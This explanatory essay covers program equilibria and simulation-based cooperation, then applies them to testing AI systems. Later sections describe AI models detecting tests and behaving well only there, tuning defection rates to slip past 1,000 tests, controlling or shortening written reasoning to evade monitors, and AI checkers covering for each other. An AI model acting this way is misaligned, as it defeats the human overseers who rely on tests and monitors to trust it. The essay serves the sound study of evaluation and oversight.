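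Letting Alice simulate Bob does not change this. If she learns that he will cooperate, her best response is to defect and collect 5. He expects that, so he defects too. Simulation works in the trust game because Alice still wants to trust Bob after seeing that he will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player needs the other to have already committed to returning cooperation.

A program game lets both players simulate each other. Each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and chooses an action. Alice's program can contain a rule for how to treat Bob's, much like the response rules discussed earlier, and she can't drop the rule after reading his code. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player gains by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term in 2004, but Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988)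 and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) had already studied such games. Reading and running the other program costs nothing in these models.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) credits all four with the same solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. If Alice and Bob both submit this program, each gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1.

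Tennenholtz and Rubinstein also proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. In any game, programs that check for a prescribed text can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach with independent strategies, as long as each player gets at least the minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible.

The solution is fragile. If Bob's version contains one extra space, the two programs no longer match and both defect. Two companies that each wrote their own version would defect against each other for the same reason, even though both programs follow the same rule. A more robust program would have to judge the other by what it does, which simulation makes possible.

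### Avoiding an infinite regress

The obvious way to use simulation is to run the other player's program and copy its action. If both players submit such a program, Alice's runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on, so neither ever produces an action.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this by changing the program slightly. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that action.

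Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 5%. Each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain is certain to end, after 19 simulations on average. The deepest program cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the programs the players submitted. Both players therefore always cooperate, even though each program cooperates unconditionally only 5% of the time. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

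Against a program that always defects, Alice's program still cooperates 5% of the time, so she gets 0.95 instead of 1. This small loss is worth accepting for a program that can cooperate with others whose code looks nothing like its own.

### How large ε can be

If ε is too large, Bob can exploit the free cooperation. Suppose Alice submits the ε program. Whatever Bob submits, his program defects against hers with some probability d. As long as it behaves the same way when simulated, and the random choices in separate runs are independent, nothing else about it matters. Alice's program defects with probability a = (1 − ε)d, because it must first simulate Bob's and then see a defection. Bob's average payoff is

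3(1 − d)(1 − a) + 5d(1 − a) + da = 3 + 2d − 3a − da.

Substituting for a gives

3 + (3ε − 1)d − (1 − ε)d².

If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the last two terms can be positive, so Bob's best choice is never to defect. If ε is above 1/3, the middle term outweighs the last one when d is small enough, so Bob gains by defecting occasionally.

Bob can gain by defecting occasionally even when always defecting would leave him worse off, so checking only whether he gains by always defecting would give the wrong limit on ε. If he always defects (d = 1), his payoff is 1 + 4ε, which exceeds 3 only if ε is above 1/2. At ε = 0.4, always defecting would earn him 2.6, but defecting one time in six earns him about 3.02.

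Occasional defection is harder to deter because Alice's program reacts to a separate run of Bob's program. If Bob rarely defects, Alice is nearly always cooperating when he does, so each defection raises his payoff by about 2. Her punishments nearly always come when he is cooperating, and each lowers his payoff by 3. She simulates him only 1 − ε of the time, so the punishments deter him if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, which again gives ε ≤ 1/3.

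The limit depends on the payoffs. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5. The limit in that game is 2/3, whether Bob defects occasionally or every time.

### What simulation-based programs can sustain

Oesterheld's program looks back only one step, and it can run forever if it simulates more than one opponent. With two opponents and ε = 5%, each simulation would start almost two more on average, and the process would end only about 5% of the time.

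Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, design a program that avoids both problems. It uses a sequence of random numbers to draw the number of imaginary rounds that have already taken place. It then simulates all the programs in each of those rounds, giving them only the later part of the sequence so that each runs as if it were in an earlier round, and responds to the whole record. A program in the first round acts without simulating anyone, so the process has to end. The programs must store their results, because otherwise they would repeat the same simulations so often that the expected running time would be infinite for small ε.

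If the programs share the same random numbers, they agree on which round they are in, and the program game works like a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem for this case. Without shared random numbers, their program can't sustain every outcome the theorem covers, even with two players. They show this with another trust game, in which Alice has $3 that she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, the money doubles, and Bob either returns $4 or keeps all $6.

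Suppose Bob's program keeps everything with probability q. Alice's program detects this in simulation with probability at most q, and it refuses to send the money independently of what the real Bob is about to do. Bob then gets at least

(1 − q)(2 + 4q),

which is 2.25 at q = 1/4, compared with 2 if he is always honest.

A different pair of programs solves the problem. Bob's program is always honest and never simulates anyone. Alice's program runs his twice with fresh random numbers and sends the money only if it is honest both times. If his program cheated with probability q, Bob would now get (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2.

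The same approach works in the original trust game, but Alice needs five runs instead of two because stealing is more tempting there. With four runs, Bob would still gain by stealing occasionally. With five, he never steals, unlike in the simulation game, because her program does all five runs even though she expects them to show no stealing.

Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that only run one another can't achieve everything that exact copies can. In their counterexample, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate, but a pirate can try to run off with 14. Hiring lawyers restores a fair split at a small cost, but only if two pirates hire them. Both honest pirates must therefore detect the theft, and with independent random numbers this doesn't happen often enough.

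### Programs that look for a proof

Bárász and colleagues (2014) published another kind of program, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If P were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so P would be true. The axioms can prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P, and both programs cooperate. Since no program can search through infinitely many proofs, Andrew Critch developed a version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length, and Critch and colleagues (2022) studied such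 programs further. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have had a computer check the underlying theory in the proof language Lean.

In his 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that these proof-based programs and the ε program cooperate with one another, so Alice and Bob don't have to agree on a method in advance. The program that checks for an exact copy defects against all of them. When the opponent is a large neural network, proofs are much harder to use than simulations, because running the network is easy but proving anything useful about its output may be impossible.

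The ε program and the simplest proof-based program both cooperate with a program that always cooperates. This becomes a problem if running code lowers a player's payoff even slightly. Alice could then avoid that loss by submitting a program that always cooperates, since Bob's would still cooperate with it. But then Bob would gain by always defecting.

PrudentBot, another program from Bárász and colleagues, removes this temptation. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If Alice stopped checking Bob, she would fail the second test, so she has a reason to keep checking.

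### Watching a simulation together

In Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, a device simulates both players together and shows them the result before they act. The players might be programs that Alice and Bob have given to a trusted third party. With p as the chance that the device agrees to run a simulation, the procedure is:

1. With probability 1 − p, the device refuses, and the players see an empty record. Otherwise, it runs this whole procedure with copies of both players and shows them the resulting record.
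2. Both players choose an action.
3. The device adds the two actions to the record and passes it up to the level above.

Only the last pair of actions in the final record counts towards the payoffs, because the real players chose it. The copies want the real players to do well and don't care about their own simulated payoffs.

A single layer of simulation would not be enough to sustain cooperation. If the simulated players had no device of their own, anyone who saw a simulation would know that they were real and that nobody would react to their choice. The real players would therefore defect whatever they saw. The simulated players could work this out, so they would have no reason to cooperate either.

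With the full procedure, no player can tell whether there is another level above. However many layers they have seen, the chance that they are real is 1 − p. Suppose both players cooperate unless the record contains a defection, in which case they defect. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. A player who sees a clean record and cooperates can expect a real payoff of 3. If the player defects instead, there are two possibilities:

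- With probability 1 − p, the player is real and gets 5.
- With probability p, the player is a copy. Everyone further up sees the defection and defects as well, so the real player gets 1.

Defecting is therefore worth 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p, which is at most 3 when p is at least 1/2. If the device refuses 1% of the time, defecting is worth 1.04.

The chance of stopping can thus be as high as 1/2 here, compared with 1/3 for the ε program. Players watching a joint simulation see every layer below them, so a player who occasionally defects has more chances of being caught.

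Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to a repeated game in which another round follows with probability p. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real interaction to the last. The proof compares how much each round counts:

- In the repeated game, round k + 1 takes place with probability pᵏ. After scaling the total payoff by 1 − p to make it an average, that round has weight pᵏ(1 − p).
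- In the joint simulation, only the real choice counts, and the probability that exactly k layers lie below it is also pᵏ(1 − p).

Any pair of strategies therefore gives the same expected payoffs in both games. In games with any number of players, joint simulation can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, if p is high enough.

The bad equilibria of repeated games also carry over under the equivalence. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium for every p, because a player who expects the others to defect regardless of the record has no reason to cooperate. Grim trigger can also enforce unfair terms. For example, Alice could demand that Bob cooperate while she defects whenever the number of layers below them is divisible by ten. With p at 99%, Bob would get about 2.7 and Alice about 3.2, but he would still accept because refusing would lead to mutual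 defection.

Kovarik and colleagues expect joint simulation to help everyone in practice, because players have to agree to hand their decision to an agent that the device can simulate. Requiring Bob's agreement protects him from getting less than the 1 he would get without the device, but he might still accept terms that gave him only slightly more.

A known limit on the number of layers would undo cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the device never runs more than 100 layers, a player who sees 100 knows they are real and defects. A player who sees 99 then knows nobody above will reward cooperation and also defects, and the same reasoning applies down to the deepest layer. In some other games, a limited number of layers can still help.

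### Players who may be seen changing their plans

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass study translucent players, who can sometimes detect a change in each other's plans without needing programs or simulations. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma intend to cooperate, but if Bob switches to defecting, Alice notices with probability t and defects too. Switching earns Bob 5 − 4t on average, compared with 3 for cooperating, so he has no reason to switch if t is at least 1/2.

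The ε program responds to a separate run of Bob's program, but a translucent player's opponent may notice the real change of plan. If Bob is translucent, Alice therefore punishes only defections he is actually about to commit. Bob can't do better by defecting only occasionally, and the limit of 1/2 applies however often he defects.

Alice also doesn't have to bind herself to anything. If she notices Bob's switch, defecting is her best response anyway, and if she notices nothing, the risk that he would notice her switch keeps her cooperating. The weakness is that this cooperation depends on t, which a player could reduce by being good at hiding a change of plan.

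### Language models that read each other's programs

Before language models, programs were poor at interpreting other programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored this code and played randomly.

Language models can read code much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2% of the time when they scrambled every name. Models did worse on programs that used randomness.

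This accuracy may be enough to support cooperation. Suppose Alice cooperates only if a model predicts that Bob's program will cooperate, and the model is right with probability r whether Bob's program cooperates or defects. Bob then earns 3r on average by cooperating and 5 − 4r by defecting, so he does better to cooperate if r is above 5/7, or about 71%. But nobody wrote the test programs to fool the model, as a dishonest Bob would.

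Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a program that could read the opposing program and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against it. From the second stage on, each copy could also see its opponent's previous program before writing its own. The researchers told some copies just to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where that would help.

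The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, settling on variants of tit for tat. But the models themselves kept responding to each other's code. In this game and another where players collect coins on a grid, a separate model classified only 9.9% of programs after the first stage as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The copies told to deceive did not do substantially better than their opponents.

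Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix of types. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

Each program played ten rounds, so tit for tat could sustain cooperation without reading any code. This weakens the result as evidence for program equilibrium. A single round would be a better test, because the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did not cooperate in a single round without help. None of the four remedies in that study lets models read each other's programs.

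Glass tests single decisions, with strategies written in ordinary language instead of code. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or takes them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy called for. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

The winning strategy scored 59.1 points and shared only with recipients that would share with it. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol matched Opus on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 matched it on 78, so the results depend little on which model interprets the strategies.

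The tournament's results depend on which strategies take part. If every other player always took everything, no strategy would earn more than always taking. The models only applied the strategies, so the tournament doesn't show which ones they would choose themselves.

When the winning strategy played against itself, the regress returned as an ambiguity. If each player shares only if the other would, both players sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes, and the strategy's text favours neither. The model chose sharing, so cooperation here depended on how the model interpreted the strategy.

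Cooperation between programs can also be harmful. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI systems meant to check one another's work. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would rather neither reported than both did, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means covering for each other. The people relying on the checks would then want the systems to know less about one another.

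## When the simulated copy may act differently from the real player

In a program game, Alice's program reads the same program that then plays against it. In practice, she usually inspects a copy on her own computer before any money changes hands. This helps her only if the copy and the real program act alike. Bob might show her false code or change the code later. Genuine code might also detect that it is running in a test and act differently. Alice could save money by reading the assistant's stated reasons instead of running it, but those reasons may not determine what it does.

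### False or altered code

Some ordinary products already change their behaviour after inspection. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them several months after a software update. HP had programmed the delay, which made the change harder to detect.

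The trust game can tolerate a little of this. Suppose a planned theft gets past a simulation with probability f, and Bob can't tell in advance whether it will. If Alice simulates with probability p and otherwise trusts him blindly, stealing earns him 150(1 − p) + 150pf on average. He is indifferent between stealing and cooperating when

p(1 − f) = 5/6.

A simulation now saves Alice her 100 only if it reveals the theft, so with a fee of 7 she is indifferent about paying for it when Bob steals with probability q = 7/(100(1 − f)).

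| Thefts that get past a simulation | Alice simulates | Bob steals | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 7.0% | 16.25 |
| 5% | 87.7% | 7.4% | 15.8 |
| 10% | 92.6% | 7.8% | 15.3 |
| 15% | 98.0% | 8.2% | 14.7 |
| More than 16.7% | never | – | 0 |

Alice loses little until f reaches one in six. Above that, Bob gains more by stealing than by cooperating even if she simulates him every time, so she walks out.

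She can largely prevent a swap by keeping the file she tested and running it herself. This doesn't help against a program that behaves differently once it is handling real money.

### Changes that the other player cannot see

The best-known case of a product detecting its tests is the Volkswagen scandal. The diesel cars ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road, but the software switched them temporarily to a cleaner mode when it detected an emissions test.

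Such behaviour can arise without anyone planning it. Kovařík, Petersen and their co-authors also describe an experiment with evolving digital organisms. The researchers wanted to keep out organisms that copied themselves quickly, so they measured copying rates in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly in every episode except the measured ones.

Duclaux and colleagues give a condition under which inspection achieves nothing. In their model of partial transparency, each program acts on a belief about the other. Bob has undetectable deviations if, for every program he might submit, every belief it might receive about Alice's program, and every action x, he could submit another program that

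- leaves Alice's program with exactly the same belief about him, and
- plays x when it receives that belief about hers.

They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game.

1. Take two programs in equilibrium, and suppose that Alice's plays a and Bob's plays b.
2. Let x be Bob's best response to a. By assumption, he could submit a program that plays x and looks the same to Alice's program.
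3. Her program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still play a. Bob would therefore get whatever x earns against a.
4. He can't gain by switching programs in equilibrium, so b must already be a best response to a. The same argument applies to Alice, which makes (a, b) a Nash equilibrium of the base game.
5. Conversely, the players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the base game by submitting programs that ignore their input and play its actions.

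In the trust game, undetectable deviations by Bob are enough to rule out trust. If Alice's program trusted him, his best response would be to steal, and she would then do better with a program that always walks out.

The condition depends on which part of the code Alice sees, not how much. Suppose Bob shows her a million lines but hides the one that determines whether the assistant steals. He can change that line without her noticing, so seeing the rest doesn't protect her. If she saw only that line, she would know what she needed.

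Duclaux and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tests. If Alice sees only how Bob's program behaves on certain inputs, he can change its behaviour on all the others without her knowledge. Testing can therefore deter him only if his program can't distinguish test inputs from those in real use.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Most real inspections give only partial information about the other player's action. To study these cases, Duclaux and colleagues ran computer experiments with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1.

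Duclaux and colleagues used eight simple programs. Two always take the same action, four simulate how the opponent would treat certain other programs, and two search for proofs about what the opponent will do. In the experiments, a program receives a list of probabilities, one for each program that its opponent might be, rather than the opponent's code. It works out which of those possible opponents it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total reaches a minimum called its caution.

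Transparency, from 0 to 1, is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this list removes on average. In one version of the experiment, a program is most likely to mistake its opponent for one that behaves similarly, and in the other, for one with similar code. For each level of caution, Duclaux and colleagues raised transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step, they computed the equilibria and simulated populations that started as random mixtures of programs and in which more successful programs spread.

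The table shows the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

| Caution | Confusion by behaviour | Confusion by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change is abrupt: with confusion by behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end up defecting, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle and both players cooperate about 20% of the time. Programs with a caution of 1 need full transparency to cooperate, because anything less leaves some probability on opponents they would not cooperate with.

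The low-transparency results also show that cooperation can fail even when the theorem's condition doesn't hold. At any transparency above zero, each of the eight programs gives its opponent a slightly different list, so neither player has undetectable deviations. But a slight difference rarely moves the total across the minimum, so the opponent usually acts as it would have anyway. To support cooperation, a change in Bob's program must alter what Alice does, not just what she sees.

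The exact thresholds come from eight very simple programs and could differ with others, so they matter less than the general pattern. A few outcomes also depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. The table assumes one answer. Under the other, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

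### A thousand tests

Passing tests may be weaker evidence than it looks, even if a program can't distinguish tests from real use. In the 2025 testing model of Kovařík and colleagues, a company runs an AI system on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times, but only if it passed every test. Suppose Alice is the company and thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob's program would rather defect than comply.

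If such a program defected on a fixed 1% of inputs, it would almost certainly fail testing. After 1,000 tests with no defections, the chance that Alice was facing such a program would be less than 1 in 20,000.

A strategic program would choose its defection rate with the tests in mind. Suppose it gains 1 from each defection in real use and nothing from complying. It has no memory of earlier inputs, so it must defect with the same probability q in tests and in use. It maximises

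(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000q,

which is its chance of passing multiplied by the number of times it then expects to defect. The best choice is q = 1/1,001, or about once in 1,000 inputs. It passes with a probability of about 37% and then defects ten times on average. If Alice started at 50%, a clean record brings her estimate down only to 27%.

Doubling the number of tests would halve a strategic program's rate of defection, but the program would still pass about 37% of the time, so Alice would not be much more likely to catch it.

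The result also depends on the program having nothing to gain from honest use. If complying pays v each time and defecting pays 1, the best defection rate after n tests is

q = 1 − n/((n + 1)(1 − v)),

or zero if this is negative. With 1,000 tests, a program that gets just 1/1,001 as much from complying as from defecting would never defect. In the original trust game, v is 25/150, or 1/6, and Bob steals 40% of the time if Alice runs one test, 20% with two, 10% with three, 4% with four and never with five. These are the same five runs that kept him honest in the program game. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) works through a case with a single test, in which investing a client's money pays the agent 1 and stealing it pays 3. The agent steals a quarter of the time, and by the formula above a second test would stop it completely.

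*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) finds a similar effect when the number of tests is random. Even an agent that prefers to misbehave acts well most of the time, if not always. As with joint simulation, the agent is more likely to behave well because it doesn't know which situation is real.

Bob can therefore benefit from a program that forgets. If it remembered its tests, it could detect when they were over and would then steal, so Alice would refuse to deal with it. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives an example in which giving the player in Bob's role a perfect memory hurts both players. Developers can design an AI agent to discard information, whereas a person can't credibly promise to forget.

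Kovařík, Petersen and their co-authors warn against taking the formula too literally. Enough tests will reduce harm to almost nothing only if Alice recognises every defection. If Bob's assistant can pass off a theft as an unlucky investment, she will count the test as clean. The model also assumes that her policy is fixed in advance. Otherwise, if tests cost money and she expected them all to come back clean, she would again be tempted to skip them.

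The calculation fails if the program can recognise a test. It can then behave well in all 1,000 tests whatever it does later, so a clean record leaves Alice's estimate at 50%, and further tests don't help. In some versions of the model, even a program that only occasionally finds out whether it is being tested passes every test, however many Alice runs.

### Whether current models recognise tests

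Developers try to make tests resemble real use, with some success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 past internal coding tasks. For each task, Astra took over at the last step, while another model supplied the tool responses. A judge model then compared the result with the original record and picked the simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would have done so about 50% of the time.

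Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these simulations, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehavior for Astra and 73 for Sol, a reduction of 53%. The reduction was about 57% without the tasks where either model had voiced suspicion, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, though unvoiced suspicion still might.

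Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that studies deception by AI systems, found much higher rates in its own tests. Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, and partly because it had only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

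These rates are far above the one in six at which trust broke down in the table of undetected thefts. But that limit applies only to undetected thefts, and a program can suspect a test without acting on its suspicion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but could not yet say how much this affected Astra's behavior. AISI added that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A program that makes this mistake may be careless with real money because it thinks the money is fake.

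A test can still represent real behaviour when the model is suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If an odd request makes a model suspicious in a test, the same request would probably make it suspicious in real use too. To separate the two causes, the case study compares test records with records of real work that AISI staff had done with a coding assistant. Alice likewise needs to know whether Bob's program is more suspicious in her sandbox than it would be if she trusted it with her savings.

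### Reading the reasons instead of running the program

A cheap, imperfect check can be better for Alice than an expensive, perfect simulation, as long as it misses very few planned thefts. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and Alice could ask for this text instead of paying the programmer 7. Suppose reading it costs her 1 and reveals 90% of planned thefts. By the same formulas as before, Bob steals 1.1% of the time and Alice gets 23.6, compared with 16.25 from a perfect simulation. If the text reveals only 80% of planned thefts, more than one in six goes undetected, so reading it can't sustain trust however little it costs.

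The model's written reasoning may leave out much of what determines its action, because the model produces both and one need not determine the other. *Position* (2026), a paper on consistency in language models, proposes a test in which a researcher changes the factors in the prompt that the reasoning presents as decisive, then runs the model again. The reasoning counts as faithful if the model's behaviour matches what the reasoning implies in both the original and the altered case. For example, if Bob's assistant writes that it will cooperate because Alice's contract forbids withdrawals, she can delete that clause and see whether its behaviour changes. But she has to run the assistant to do this, and she was trying to avoid that expense.

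The share of thefts that the text reveals can also fall over time. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less, which occasionally let it evade monitors that saw only the reasoning. Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and judged that monitors could catch many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Written reasoning matters most for catching subtler misconduct, such as deliberately poor work, which could pass for an honest mistake.

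If Bob's program can change what it does without changing the text it writes, Alice can't detect the deviation if she only reads that text. Training the program to write more reassuring text would then make her more confident without making her any safer.

This weakness also affects the evidence on whether models recognise tests, since most of the rates above come from reading what the models wrote. Researchers at OpenAI state that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Anthropic reports significant rates of such awareness in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, and adds that the model doesn't always put it into words. A test record with no mention of testing therefore doesn't show that the model believed the situation was real.
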